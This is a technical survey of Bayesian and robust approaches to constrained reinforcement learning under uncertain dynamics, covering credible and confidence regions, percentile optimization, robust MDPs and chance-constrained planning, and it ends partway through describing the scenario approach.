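# Bayesian and distributionally robust treatments of unknown dynamics in constrained reinforcement learning

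## What does the learner not know, and what could it promise?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the learner, or agent) makes a sequence of decisions and uses the results to improve them. In constrained reinforcement learning, the learner must collect as much reward as it can while keeping something unwanted, such as collisions or side effects, under a limit. Whether it stays under the limit depends on how the system responds to each action, which the learner rarely knows exactly. It has recorded data or a simulator, and either may be inaccurate by an unknown amount.

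Two families of methods deal with this gap. Bayesian methods put a probability distribution on the ways the system might behave and require the cost limit to hold for most of them. Robust and distributionally robust methods define a set around an estimate and require the limit to hold for every member of the set. Researchers in both families describe their results as "safe with 95% confidence", but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

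### The model and the budget

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in a state $s$, the learner takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the system moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The function $P$ is the transition kernel, also called the dynamics. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, scores a policy by its expected discounted return:

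$$J_r(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ gives later rewards less weight. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the process stops at each step, so $\gamma=0.99$ corresponds to runs of 100 steps on average.

A constrained MDP adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a budget $d$. The expected discounted cost $J_c(\pi,P)$ has the same form as the return, with $c$ in place of $r$, and the learner has to solve

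$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi,P^\star)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,P^\star)\le d,$$

where $P^\star$ is the true kernel. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pose the problem this way for a learner that must stay within budget even while it is still learning, though they add up costs over a fixed number of steps instead of discounting them. Writing the kernel into the notation, as *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also does, is a useful habit, because one policy has a different cost under each candidate kernel. Note too that the budget limits an average over runs. A policy can be within budget and still have some very costly runs.

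### Randomness and ignorance

Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, use the example of a car to separate two kinds of uncertainty. A car pushed twice with the same force will not reach exactly the same speed, because of many small effects that nobody can track. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains even for someone who knows the transition kernel. If the car's mass is known only to be between 950 and 1,050 kg, that uncertainty is epistemic, and a better scale reduces it. In an MDP, the transition probabilities describe the aleatoric uncertainty, while the epistemic uncertainty, which is the subject here, is about which kernel is true.

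Small errors in the kernel matter because they add up. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, build a two-state example that turns easily into one about cost. A machine is either working, at no cost, or broken for good, at a cost of 1 per step. The estimated kernel gives it no chance of breaking, so the predicted cost is 0. Under the true kernel it breaks with probability $q=0.01$ at each step, and the expected discounted cost is

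$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-q)}.$$

This comes to 0.83 out of a possible 10 with $\gamma=0.9$, and 49.7 out of a possible 100 with $\gamma=0.99$. The difference is due entirely to the longer horizon, since the error in the kernel is one percentage point in both cases.

Lobel and Parr prove that no two kernels this close together can produce a larger difference. The older bound, known as the simulation lemma, gives 99 in the second case, which is nearly useless, because its proof lets the misplaced probability exceed 1. For very small errors the two bounds agree, and the largest possible difference then grows roughly with the square of the horizon. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes the result as a sign that further improvement has to come from how the simulator is trained, since a sharper analysis could add little.

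Planning with the average of the plausible kernels can underestimate the expected cost. In an example from *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026), a system remains in its start state with probability $X$ at each step and otherwise ends. The learner considers all values of $X$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. If each step in the start state costs 1, the expected discounted cost is $1/(1-\gamma X)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a budget of 2, plugging in the average value $X=0.5$ gives a cost of 1.82, which is within budget, but averaging the cost over $X$ gives 2.56, which is over. The budget holds for only 56% of the values of $X$, and the worst-case cost is 10.

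Planning with the average kernel fails because the true kernel $X$ is unknown but fixed. Benyamine and colleagues call such a kernel static, as opposed to one redrawn at every step. Averaging treats uncertainty about $X$ as if it were noise redrawn at every step. Such noise tends to cancel out over a run, but a wrong belief about $X$ stays wrong throughout.

### From data to a distribution or a set

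A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over kernels that expresses what it believes before seeing data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each kernel by the probability of the data under that kernel, then rescales the result to give the posterior. This arithmetic can be very simple when the number of states is finite. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual prior for this case, the Dirichlet distribution. Its parameters behave like counts, so the learner updates them by adding the number of times it saw each transition.

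*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) gives an example with three possible next states, whose true probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. In ten recorded transitions, these states occurred 3, 2 and 5 times, respectively. These counts update a Dirichlet(1,1,1) prior, which treats all distributions over the three states as equally likely, to a Dirichlet(4,3,6) posterior with means of 0.31, 0.23 and 0.46.

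A credible region is a set of kernels that contains a stated share of the posterior probability, such as 95%. Petrik and Russell build one by centring it on the posterior mean and finding the smallest radius that encloses that share.

A confidence region needs no prior. It is the output of a procedure that turns data into a set, and what recommends the procedure is its coverage: how often, over repeated data sets from one fixed true kernel, the set contains that kernel. A 95% procedure must reach 95% whatever the true kernel is. For $n$ recorded transitions from one state and action, in a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions, a common region contains every distribution $p$ with

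$$\|p-\bar p\|_1\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}},$$

where $\bar p$ holds the observed frequencies, the left side adds up the absolute differences, and $\delta$ is the permitted rate of failure. In the three-state example, with $\delta=0.1$, the radius is 1.05, and no two distributions are ever further apart than 2. The region is so wide that it includes a kernel that always moves to the third state, although half of the recorded transitions went elsewhere. Petrik and Russell object to exactly this kind of excess.

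Coverage is easy to misread. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, imagine a 10-metre submersible with a hatch at its midpoint. Two air bubbles rise from random points along its length, and the rescuers guess that the hatch lies between them. Over many rescues the guess is right half the time, so the interval between the bubbles is a valid 50% confidence interval. But if the bubbles surface 9 metres apart, the hatch is certainly between them, and if they surface half a metre apart, the chance is about 5%. The 50% describes the procedure before the bubbles appear, not the probability that a particular interval is right. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found such misreadings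 among students, researchers and teachers of statistics.

Either kind of region can serve as an ambiguity set. A robust method judges a policy by how it performs under the worst member of this set. The kernel at the centre is called the nominal kernel, and the radius is the largest allowed distance from it. A designer can derive the set from data, or use a simulator as the centre and choose the radius by hand. In distributionally robust methods, the members of the set may be distributions over kernels.

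### An action that has not failed yet

A small example shows how the guarantees differ. A learner may take an action once. The action fails with unknown probability $p$, and failure has a cost of 1, so the expected cost is $p$. The budget is $d=0.10$. The action has not failed in 20 independent trials.

With a uniform prior on $p$ the posterior is Beta(1,21), the two-outcome version of the Dirichlet, and

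$$\Pr(p\le x\mid D)=1-(1-x)^{21},$$

where $D$ stands for the data. The posterior mean is $1/22$, or 0.045, less than half the budget. The 95th percentile is 0.133, which is over it. So the action passes on average and fails at 95% confidence. The posterior probability that it is within budget is 89%.

The result is similar without a prior. After 20 clean trials, the exact upper 95% confidence limit is 0.139. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains the rule of three, a shortcut from drug safety that approximates this limit as $3/n$, or 0.15 here.

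### Three meanings of "safe with 95% confidence"

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that a method returns after seeing the data $D$. The first meaning is a posterior guarantee:

$$\Pr_{P}\big[J_c(\hat\pi,P)\le d \,\big|\, D\big]\ge 0.95$$

A Bayesian guarantee treats the data as fixed and the kernel as random, and says that the policy satisfies the budget with posterior probability at least 95%. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) uses this type of guarantee for physical systems, defining safety as the posterior probability that the state never leaves a safe set.

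The second is a coverage guarantee:

$$\Pr_{D}\big[J_c(\hat\pi(D),P^\star)\le d \,\big|\, P^\star\big]\ge 0.95\quad\text{for every } P^\star$$

Now the kernel is fixed and the data are random. Whatever the true kernel is, the procedure returns a policy within budget on at least 95% of the data sets it might have seen.

The third is a worst-case guarantee, and no probability appears in it:

$$J_c(\hat\pi,P)\le d\quad\text{for every } P\in\mathcal{P}$$

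where $\mathcal{P}$ is the ambiguity set. Any "95%" has to come from the way somebody built $\mathcal{P}$.

The posterior guarantee can be taken at face value only if the prior fairly describes the systems the learner could face and the model of how the data arose is right. In the example, if a large number of actions have failure probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each is tested 20 times, 89% of those that never fail are within budget. If the actions come from a worse population, the share is lower, but the formula still gives 89%.

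The coverage guarantee needs no such population, but it does need the data to come from $P^\star$ in the assumed way (independent trials, in the example) and the procedure to be fixed before anyone sees the results. Consider the rule "approve the action after 20 clean trials, otherwise use a fallback that is surely within budget". If $p$ is 0.5, the rule almost never errs, because 20 trials would almost never all be clean. The rule errs most when $p$ is just above 0.10, wrongly approving the action on about 12% of data sets. Reducing that to 5% requires 29 clean trials. The posterior guarantee requires 28, so after exactly 28 the action is "safe with 95% confidence" in the posterior sense but narrowly not in the coverage sense. The two numbers happen to be close because the prior is uniform, which here has the effect of one extra clean trial.

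Once the uncertainty set is chosen, the worst-case guarantee follows by arithmetic, but it applies to the real system only if $P^\star$ is in the set. With the set $0\le p\le 0.08$, the action passes. That result is correct for every $p$ in the set, but it guarantees nothing if the true $p$ is 0.12. With the wider set $0\le p\le 0.133$, the action fails.

A worst-case guarantee over $\mathcal{P}$ can imply one of the others, depending on how $\mathcal{P}$ was constructed. If $\mathcal{P}$ holds 95% of the posterior, a policy that meets the budget on all of $\mathcal{P}$ has the posterior guarantee. If $\mathcal{P}$ is a 95% confidence region, the procedure has the coverage guarantee. Petrik and Russell prove a version of each for lower bounds on return. The converse does not hold. If the budget in the example is raised to 0.15, 97% of the posterior satisfies it. But the central 95% credible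 region, which cuts 2.5% from each end, reaches up to 0.161, so a method that requires the region's worst member to meet the budget would still reject the action.

All three depend on something the learner brings to the data. Vignola and colleagues state that without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics, nobody can certify any policy as safe. Their coverage guarantee assumes a known limit on how far the true dynamics can be from a prior estimate. It also assumes that at least one policy stays under budget by some margin for every kernel this limit allows.

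## What does the percentile criterion promise, and how is it computed?

A policy's return depends on the kernel, so a posterior over kernels gives each policy a distribution of possible returns. To compare two policies, a planner has to reduce each distribution to a single number, such as its mean. Two policies with the same mean can still differ greatly in how far the real return might fall below it.

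The shortfall can matter even when data are plentiful. Mannor (2007), in *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty*, describes a clothing retailer with records on 1.7 million customers that had to decide when to mail catalogues. He modelled the problem with 64 states and re-estimated the model from 250 subsamples of 657,000 observations each. The estimated average value had a standard deviation of $2 across subsamples, on values of roughly $24 to $31. Optimization also adds bias, because the policy with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose value is overestimated.

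### The criterion

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, proposed to maximize the return that a policy reaches under most of the posterior. They meant this as a less conservative alternative to guarding against the worst kernel in a set. Their percentile criterion is

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_P\big[J_r(\pi,P)\ge y\,\big|\,D\big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

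The planner chooses a policy and the largest return $y$ it can guarantee for that policy. This applies the previous section's posterior guarantee to reward, but a limit on cost needs further work. Setting $\delta=0$ gives the worst case over the posterior, and $\delta=0.5$ gives the median. Usually $\delta$ is small, such as 0.05.

For a fixed policy, the best $y$ is the $\delta$-quantile of its return over the posterior. In finance this quantile is known as value at risk:

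$$\mathrm{VaR}_\delta[X]=\sup\{t:\Pr[X\ge t]\ge 1-\delta\}.$$

The criterion therefore amounts to maximizing $\mathrm{VaR}_\delta[J_r(\pi,P)]$ over policies. Since $X$ is a return, not a loss, a higher value at risk is better. The quantile is over kernels only, because $J_r$ already averages over the randomness within a run.

Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, introduced a small example that is useful for comparing methods. A start state has one action, which leads to one of three end states with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior over the three probabilities is Dirichlet(10,10,1), and $\delta=0.2$. If $q$ is the probability of the bad outcome, the expected return is

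$$0.25(1-q)-q=0.25-1.25\,q.$$

Merging the two good outcomes adds their Dirichlet parameters, so $q$ has a Beta(1,20) distribution, with mean $1/21$ and $\Pr(q\le x\mid D)=1-(1-x)^{20}$. The mean return is 0.190. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives $x=1-0.2^{1/20}=0.0773$, so the percentile return is 0.153. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) reuses the example and gives 0.17, which is slightly too high because a return of at least 0.17 has a posterior probability of 73%, below the required 80%.

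*Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes the percentile criterion for ignoring mean performance, even when several policies share the best percentile, and for ignoring everything below the quantile. In the example, the worst fifth of the posterior has an average return of 0.098. If every kernel in that fifth were certain to lead to the bad outcome, that average would fall to −1, but the criterion's value would still be 0.153.

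### Why nobody optimizes it exactly

Delage and Mannor proved that optimizing the percentile criterion is NP-hard in general, so an efficient exact algorithm is very unlikely to exist. Mannor notes that the problem remains NP-hard when the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain. Dynamic programming, the standard method for MDPs, computes a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. This works for expected returns under a known kernel because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Quantiles don't generally add in this way, because the 5th percentile of a sum depends on whether the errors in its parts tend to occur together or cancel.

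There is a convenient exception. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the transitions are known and the posterior over the rewards is normal, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Theta$, then the return is normal too, and its $\delta$-quantile is

$$x^\top\mu-\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)\sqrt{x^\top\Theta x},$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For $\delta<1/2$ this expression is concave in $x$, and the values of $x$ that policies can produce satisfy linear constraints. Standard solvers for second-order cone programs can find the optimum.

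Uncertain transitions are harder, because the return depends on them through a matrix inverse. For a policy with transition matrix $P_\pi$ and reward vector $r_\pi$, the values of the states are $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r_\pi$. Write $P_\pi=\bar P+\Delta$, where $\bar P$ is the posterior mean, and let $X=(I-\gamma\bar P)^{-1}$. Then

$$(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}=X+\gamma X\Delta X+\gamma^2X\Delta X\Delta X+\dots$$

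The term with a single $\Delta$ averages to zero. The average of the next term depends only on posterior variances and covariances, which have simple formulas for a Dirichlet. Delage and Mannor keep the series up to this term to get $F(\pi)$, which approximates the expected return of $\pi$ over the posterior.

Maximizing $F$ helps with the percentile criterion, even though $F$ contains no quantile, because the posterior narrows as data accumulate and the quantile moves toward the mean. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that the policy that maximizes $F$ falls short of the best percentile by $O(1/\sqrt{\delta N^*})$, where $N^*$ is the smallest number of observations for any state-action pair. One would expect this rate from Chebyshev's inequality, since at most a share $\delta$ of any distribution lies more than $1/\sqrt\delta$ standard deviations below its mean, and the standard deviation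 of the posterior shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N^*}$. Halving the bound takes four times as much data, and a single rarely tried action can keep the bound large.

$F$ is not concave, so a solver can get stuck at a poor policy, although global optimization methods have found useful policies. Mannor put the practical limit at about 1,000 states. A more serious drawback for safety is that the method does not return a number $y$ guaranteed to satisfy the criterion for the data at hand. The rate applies when there is enough data, but a learner needs the guarantee most when it has few observations.

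### The detour through a credible region

Most later work computes a lower bound on the best percentile instead. The recipe is to find a set $\mathcal P$ that holds at least $1-\delta$ of the posterior and then solve the robust MDP on it:

$$\hat\rho=\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J_r(\pi,P).$$

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that attains the maximum. Given the data, $\hat\pi$ and $\hat\rho$ are both fixed, and only the kernel $P$ is random. If $P$ lies in $\mathcal P$, then $J_r(\hat\pi,P)$ is at least the minimum over $\mathcal P$, which is $\hat\rho$. Therefore

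$$\Pr_P\big[J_r(\hat\pi,P)\ge\hat\rho\,\big|\,D\big]\;\ge\;\Pr_P\big[P\in\mathcal P\,\big|\,D\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

The pair $(\hat\pi,\hat\rho)$ thus satisfies the percentile criterion's constraint, so $\hat\rho$ cannot exceed the optimum $y^\star$. Behzadian and colleagues give this argument for sets of any shape.

Computation is pickier about shape. Robust MDPs are NP-hard in general, but they become tractable when the set is rectangular, meaning here that the worst case may be chosen separately for each state and action. The optimal robust values then satisfy

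$$\hat v(s)=\max_a\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}p^\top(r_{s,a}+\gamma\hat v),$$

where $r_{s,a}$ lists the reward for each possible next state. A planner can solve this equation by applying the right-hand side repeatedly.

To build the set, Behzadian and colleagues sample kernels from the posterior and average them to get the nominal kernel. For each state and action, they measure how far each sample lies from the average and take a high quantile of these distances as the radius of a region around it. The quantile must be very high for all the regions to contain the true transition probabilities at once. With $S$ states and $A$ actions there are $SA$ regions, and the simplest way to keep their total failure probability below $\delta$ is to allow each one $\delta/(SA)$. With 50 states, 5 actions and $\delta=0.05$, each region must contain 99.98% of its posterior. With fewer than 5,000 samples,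 the procedure can only return the largest sampled distance.

### Where the slack comes from

In the three-outcome example only one action is uncertain, so its region may use the whole 20%. From 100 posterior samples, Lobo and colleagues obtain a region of $L_1$ radius 0.277 around the mean. The worst distribution in the region shifts half the radius in probability to the bad outcome, the most the region allows, because the $L_1$ distance counts both the probability removed and the probability added. This raises $q$ from 0.048 to 0.186 and gives a guaranteed return of 0.017. The paper reports 0.025 because it rounds the probabilities first.

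Either figure is far below the exact percentile of 0.153. The target confidence was 80%, but the posterior probability of a return above 0.017 is 98%. The radius is also noisy with so few samples. The exact 80% region has a radius of about 0.31, which lowers the guarantee to roughly zero.

The region's radius is large mainly because the split of probability between the two good outcomes is so uncertain under the posterior. The difference between their probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.21, against 0.045 for $q$. This split doesn't affect the return, since both outcomes yield 0.25. The worst member of the region nevertheless applies the whole radius to the probability of the bad outcome, which is much less uncertain.

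Behzadian and colleagues turn this observation into a bound. Let $\hat z_{s,a}=r_{s,a}+\gamma\hat v$ be the value of each possible next state, including the reward for getting there. The span of a set along this vector is the largest difference in expected value between any two of its members:

$$\beta_{s,a}=\max_{p_1,p_2\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}(p_1-p_2)^\top\hat z_{s,a}.$$

If the set holds $1-\delta$ of the posterior and $\delta<1/2$, then

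$$0\le y^\star-\hat\rho\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,a}\beta_{s,a}.$$

At each step, the robust calculation can undervalue a member of the set by at most the span, and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ adds this up over the run. The bound does not depend on the set's volume, so a set can be very long in directions that move probability between equally valuable states without reducing performance. In the example, the region lets $q$ range from 0 to 0.186, so its span is 0.233, and the actual loss of 0.136 is well below that.

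Behzadian and colleagues address this by changing the shape of the set. They first solve the MDP for the posterior mean to get approximate values, then use these values to choose weights for the distance that make the set narrower in the direction that most affects the return. They then recompute the radius, because the reshaped set may no longer contain enough of the posterior. Across five test problems, this reduced the gap between the guaranteed return and the return predicted by the mean kernel by a factor of 2.8 (geometric mean).

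Reshaping cannot remove all of the slack. The paper reports that its reshaped set guarantees 0.16 in the three-outcome example, but this cannot be a valid 80% bound because it is above the exact percentile. A region defined by distance from the posterior mean extends equally far on both sides of it, so it also excludes kernels whose $q$ is surprisingly low, even though a low $q$ is favorable. Even with the best possible shape, such a region guarantees at most 0.135.

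### Protecting only the values that matter

Behzadian and colleagues still require the set to contain the true kernel with high probability. Petrik and Russell had already shown that this is more than the guarantee needs. If a credible region contains the true distribution $p$ for some state and action, its worst case is a valid lower bound on $p^\top v$ for every conceivable value function $v$, and hence for every policy. But the planner will deploy one policy, with one robust value function $\hat v$. It is enough that

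$$\min_{p'\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}p'^\top\hat v\;\le\;p^\top\hat v$$

holds with high posterior probability for that $\hat v$.

For a given $v$, let $g(v)$ be the level that $p^\top v$ reaches with posterior probability $1-\delta/(SA)$. The inequality has the required probability exactly when at least one member of the set has expected value $g(v)$ or less, so the set need not contain the true kernel. If only one value function matters, the set can be a single point. In the three-outcome example, any distribution with $q=0.0773$ works and gives the exact answer, 0.153.

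The difficulty is that the relevant value function depends on the set, and the set on the value function. The algorithm of Petrik and Russell, called RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), goes back and forth between them:

1. Start with one candidate value function.
2. For each state and action, build the smallest $L_1$ ball that gives a valid bound for all candidates so far.
3. Solve the robust MDP on these balls, which gives a new value function.
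4. If the balls also give a valid bound for the new function, stop. Otherwise add it to the candidates and return to step 2.

If the loop stops, the bound holds with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. The loop is not guaranteed to stop, so after a fixed number of rounds the algorithm can use credible regions instead wherever the check still fails.

Petrik and Russell tested how much slack this removes. For a single action with five possible next states, they simulated 200 data sets and set the confidence level at 95%. The bound from the credible region was never above the true return. The RSVF bound was above it about 5% of the time, which is the rate the confidence level allows. In RiverSwim, a standard test problem with six states and two actions, neither bound was ever above the true return, so RSVF was also too cautious when there were several states.

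### Taking the quantile at each state

Lobo and colleagues do away with the explicit set. They replace the worst case in the robust Bellman equation with a quantile over the posterior:

$$(\mathcal T v)(s)=\max_a\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big[\tilde p_{s,a}^\top(r_{s,a}+\gamma v)\big],$$

where $\tilde p_{s,a}$ is the random transition distribution under the posterior. If the posterior is normal, the quantile equals the mean minus $\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ standard deviations, so each action pays a penalty in proportion to the uncertainty about its value.

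The algorithm is ordinary value iteration with one extra step. It draws $M$ kernels from the posterior and starts with all values at zero. For each state and action, it computes the one-step return under each of the $M$ kernels and takes the empirical $\alpha$-quantile. It assigns each state the highest of these quantiles over actions, and repeats until the values barely change. The process converges because each round multiplies the difference between any two value functions by at most $\gamma$.

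To get overall confidence $1-\delta$, Lobo and colleagues set $\alpha=\delta/S$, where $S$ is the number of states. Let $\hat v$ be the limit of the iteration and $\hat\pi$ its deterministic policy. By the definition of the quantile, the one-step return of $\hat\pi$'s action in state $s$ falls below $\hat v(s)$ with posterior probability at most $\delta/S$. By a union bound, the return is at least $\hat v(s)$ in every state with probability at least $1-\delta$. When this holds, evaluating $\hat\pi$ iteratively under the true kernel, starting from $\hat v$, never lowers the values, so the true values of $\hat\pi$ are at least $\hat v$ in every state.

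Credible regions normally use the stricter $\delta/(SA)$, because they are meant to contain the whole kernel, including the transitions of actions that the policy never takes. With 50 states, 5 actions and $\delta=0.05$, this raises the normal multiplier modestly, from 3.09 at $\delta/S$ to 3.54 at $\delta/(SA)$. A Bayesian who only wants a bound for the returned policy can use $\delta/S$, since the argument above also holds for credible regions at that level.

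The size of the sets matters more. The value-at-risk recursion is equivalent to a robust MDP whose set, for each state and action, contains every distribution with an expected value above the quantile. Lobo and colleagues compare these sets with credible regions as the data grow and the posterior becomes normal. In at least one direction, any credible region is then larger by a factor of at least

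$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\alpha}}}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)},$$

where the numerator contains the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the chi-squared distribution with $S-1$ degrees of freedom. A credible region has to enclose a cloud of points in $S-1$ dimensions, whereas the quantile concerns a single dimension, the one along the value function. At $\alpha=0.05$ the factor is 1.9 for 5 states and 4.95 for 50.

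The advantage is somewhat smaller than these figures in a full problem, because 95% confidence overall requires a smaller $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.05/S$, the factor is 1.6 for 5 states and 3.0 for 50. It still grows roughly as the square root of the number of states. In the paper's benchmarks, the recursion gave the best percentile return on most problems at $\delta=0.05$.

In the three-outcome example, the recursion gives the exact value of 0.153 with $\alpha=\delta$. Using $\alpha=\delta/S$ with four states would give 0.076. Splitting $\delta$ across the states is unnecessary because three of them are end states whose values are certain.

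RSVF and the value-at-risk recursion both need the Bayesian reading of probability. They require a bound for only one value function, $\hat v$, which is fixed once the data are given. Under a coverage guarantee, the data are random and $\hat v$ changes with them, so a bound that is valid for each value function separately may fail for the one selected using the data. A confidence region that contains the true kernel avoids this problem because its bound holds for all value functions at once. Some of the apparent excess size of the larger sets is therefore needed for a guarantee that doesn't use a prior.

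Even the value-at-risk recursion can fall far below the true percentile when there are many uncertain states. Suppose a policy passes through ten states once each, without discounting, and the posterior errors in the one-step returns are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The errors partly cancel, so the 5th percentile of the total lies $1.645\sqrt{10}\,\sigma$, or $5.2\sigma$, below the mean. The recursion subtracts $2.576\sigma$ at every state, $25.8\sigma$ in all, as if every estimate were badly wrong in the same direction. Lobo and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it ignores correlations between states and actions. They suggest a recursion based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. CVaR is easier to optimize and never exceeds the value at risk.

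## How can a cost limit be made to hold for most plausible models?

The percentile criterion gives a return that holds for most of the posterior. A constrained learner needs the same kind of assurance about its cost, and it can write the requirement directly into its planning problem:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[J_r(\pi,P)\,\big|\,D\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_P\big[J_c(\pi,P)\le d\,\big|\,D\big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

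The condition on the right is a posterior chance constraint, which imposes the first section's posterior guarantee during planning. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, point out that a chance constraint on one quantity is the same as a limit on its value at risk. Here, the posterior $(1-\delta)$-quantile of the expected cost must not exceed $d$. The planner may also replace the average return in the objective with a percentile.

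### Two limits that look similar

A simpler requirement is that the cost averaged over the posterior stay within budget, $\mathbb{E}_P[J_c(\pi,P)\mid D]\le d$. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) measures violations in this averaged way. Another possibility is to limit the share of runs that are costly. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, require

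$$\Pr\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\le d\Big]\ge 1-\delta,$$

where the probability is over the randomness within a run, under one true kernel.

Two equally likely models, A and B, are enough to show how the three limits differ. Let the budget be 1 and $\delta=0.1$, and suppose the limit on costly runs applies to runs pooled over both models.

| Policy | Cost of a run | Average over posterior | Posterior chance constraint | Limit on costly runs |
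|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 0 under A, 1.8 under B | passes (0.9) | fails (holds for half the posterior) | fails (50% over budget) |
| Erratic | under both: 0 with probability 0.6, otherwise 2 | passes (0.8) | passes (0.8 under both) | fails (40% over budget) |
| Rarely disastrous | under both: 0 with probability 0.95, otherwise 30 | fails (1.5) | fails (1.5 under both) | passes (5% over budget) |

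The fragile policy meets a limit on the average cost across models, but if B is the true model, every run is over budget. A chance constraint can also allow large costs under unlikely models. A model with 4% of the posterior and an expected cost of 100 would raise the average to at least 4, yet the policy could still satisfy a 90% chance constraint.

Papers use the name "chance-constrained MDP" for different requirements. Lu and Yi use it for the limit on costly runs. In *Distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process with Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2023), the transitions are known and the probability is over random reward vectors.

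The distinction also affects computation. To limit costly runs, a policy generally has to track the remaining budget, because the best action can depend on it. Lu and Yi therefore add the remaining budget, conservatively rounded, to the state, and compute the probability of exceeding the budget by working backwards from the end of the run. A posterior chance constraint doesn't need this, since $J_c$ is an ordinary expectation under each kernel, but it is difficult to handle because there are so many kernels.

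Belzner and Wirsing (2021) impose both kinds of probability at once in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*. They set a required probability that a run is safe and a required confidence that the policy meets it. They compute the confidence from a uniform prior and the numbers of safe and unsafe runs, as in the first section's example of the action that had not failed.

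### Guarantees for reward and cost do not add up

Suppose a warehouse robot's posterior puts 5% probability on very slippery floors, where the robot collides too often, and another 5% on floors with so much drag that its return falls below the guaranteed level $y$. The cost limit and the return guarantee each hold for 95% of the posterior, but both hold together for only 90%.

A union bound repairs this without any knowledge of how the failures overlap:

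$$\Pr[J_r<y\ \text{or}\ J_c>d]\;\le\;\Pr[J_r<y]+\Pr[J_c>d].$$

If the planner allows each guarantee to fail with probability 2.5%, both hold with probability at least 95%. For a normal posterior, this raises the safety margin from 1.645 to 1.960 standard deviations. The 5% can be split unevenly, though Geng and Xie note that a good split is usually hard to find. If the same kernels are bad for both reward and cost, the two original guarantees already held jointly at 95%, so the extra margin is unnecessary.

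A planner with posterior samples can avoid the bound by counting the samples in which both conditions hold. Using a single 95% credible region also avoids it, because if the worst return and the worst cost over that region are both acceptable, both guarantees hold whenever the true kernel is in the region.

### Why the constraint is hard to optimize

It is easy to check a given policy by sampling kernels from the posterior, evaluating the policy under each, and counting how often it exceeds the budget. Finding the best policy is much harder. Suppose the planner has 100 sampled kernels and may exceed the budget in five of them. There are about 75 million ways to choose those five. Each choice allows a different set of policies, and the union of these sets is generally not convex, so a search can stop at a local optimum. Like the percentile criterion, chance-constrained problems are NP-hard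 in general, and Geng and Xie report that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the optimum unless P = NP.

Problems with a single decision can be much easier. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2023), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, revisited the Hamlet Evaluation System, which scored the security of regions during the Vietnam War and influenced where the US Air Force struck. For each type of region and each possible score, posterior samples give the probability that the score leads to a worse outcome than the original system's. The average risk of a new scoring rule is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so limiting it gives a linear constraint. The resulting rules rated most regions as more secure and relied more on economic and social factors. Because the constraint limits an average over types of region, one type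 can still have a high risk. In an MDP the constraint is no longer linear, because an action also affects which states come next, and this effect differs between transition kernels.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach replaces the probability in the constraint with a finite list of ordinary constraints:

1. Draw $N$ kernels independently from the posterior.
2. Find the best policy that stays within budget under every one of them.
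3. Bound the violating share, which is the posterior probability of the kernels under which this policy exceeds the budget.

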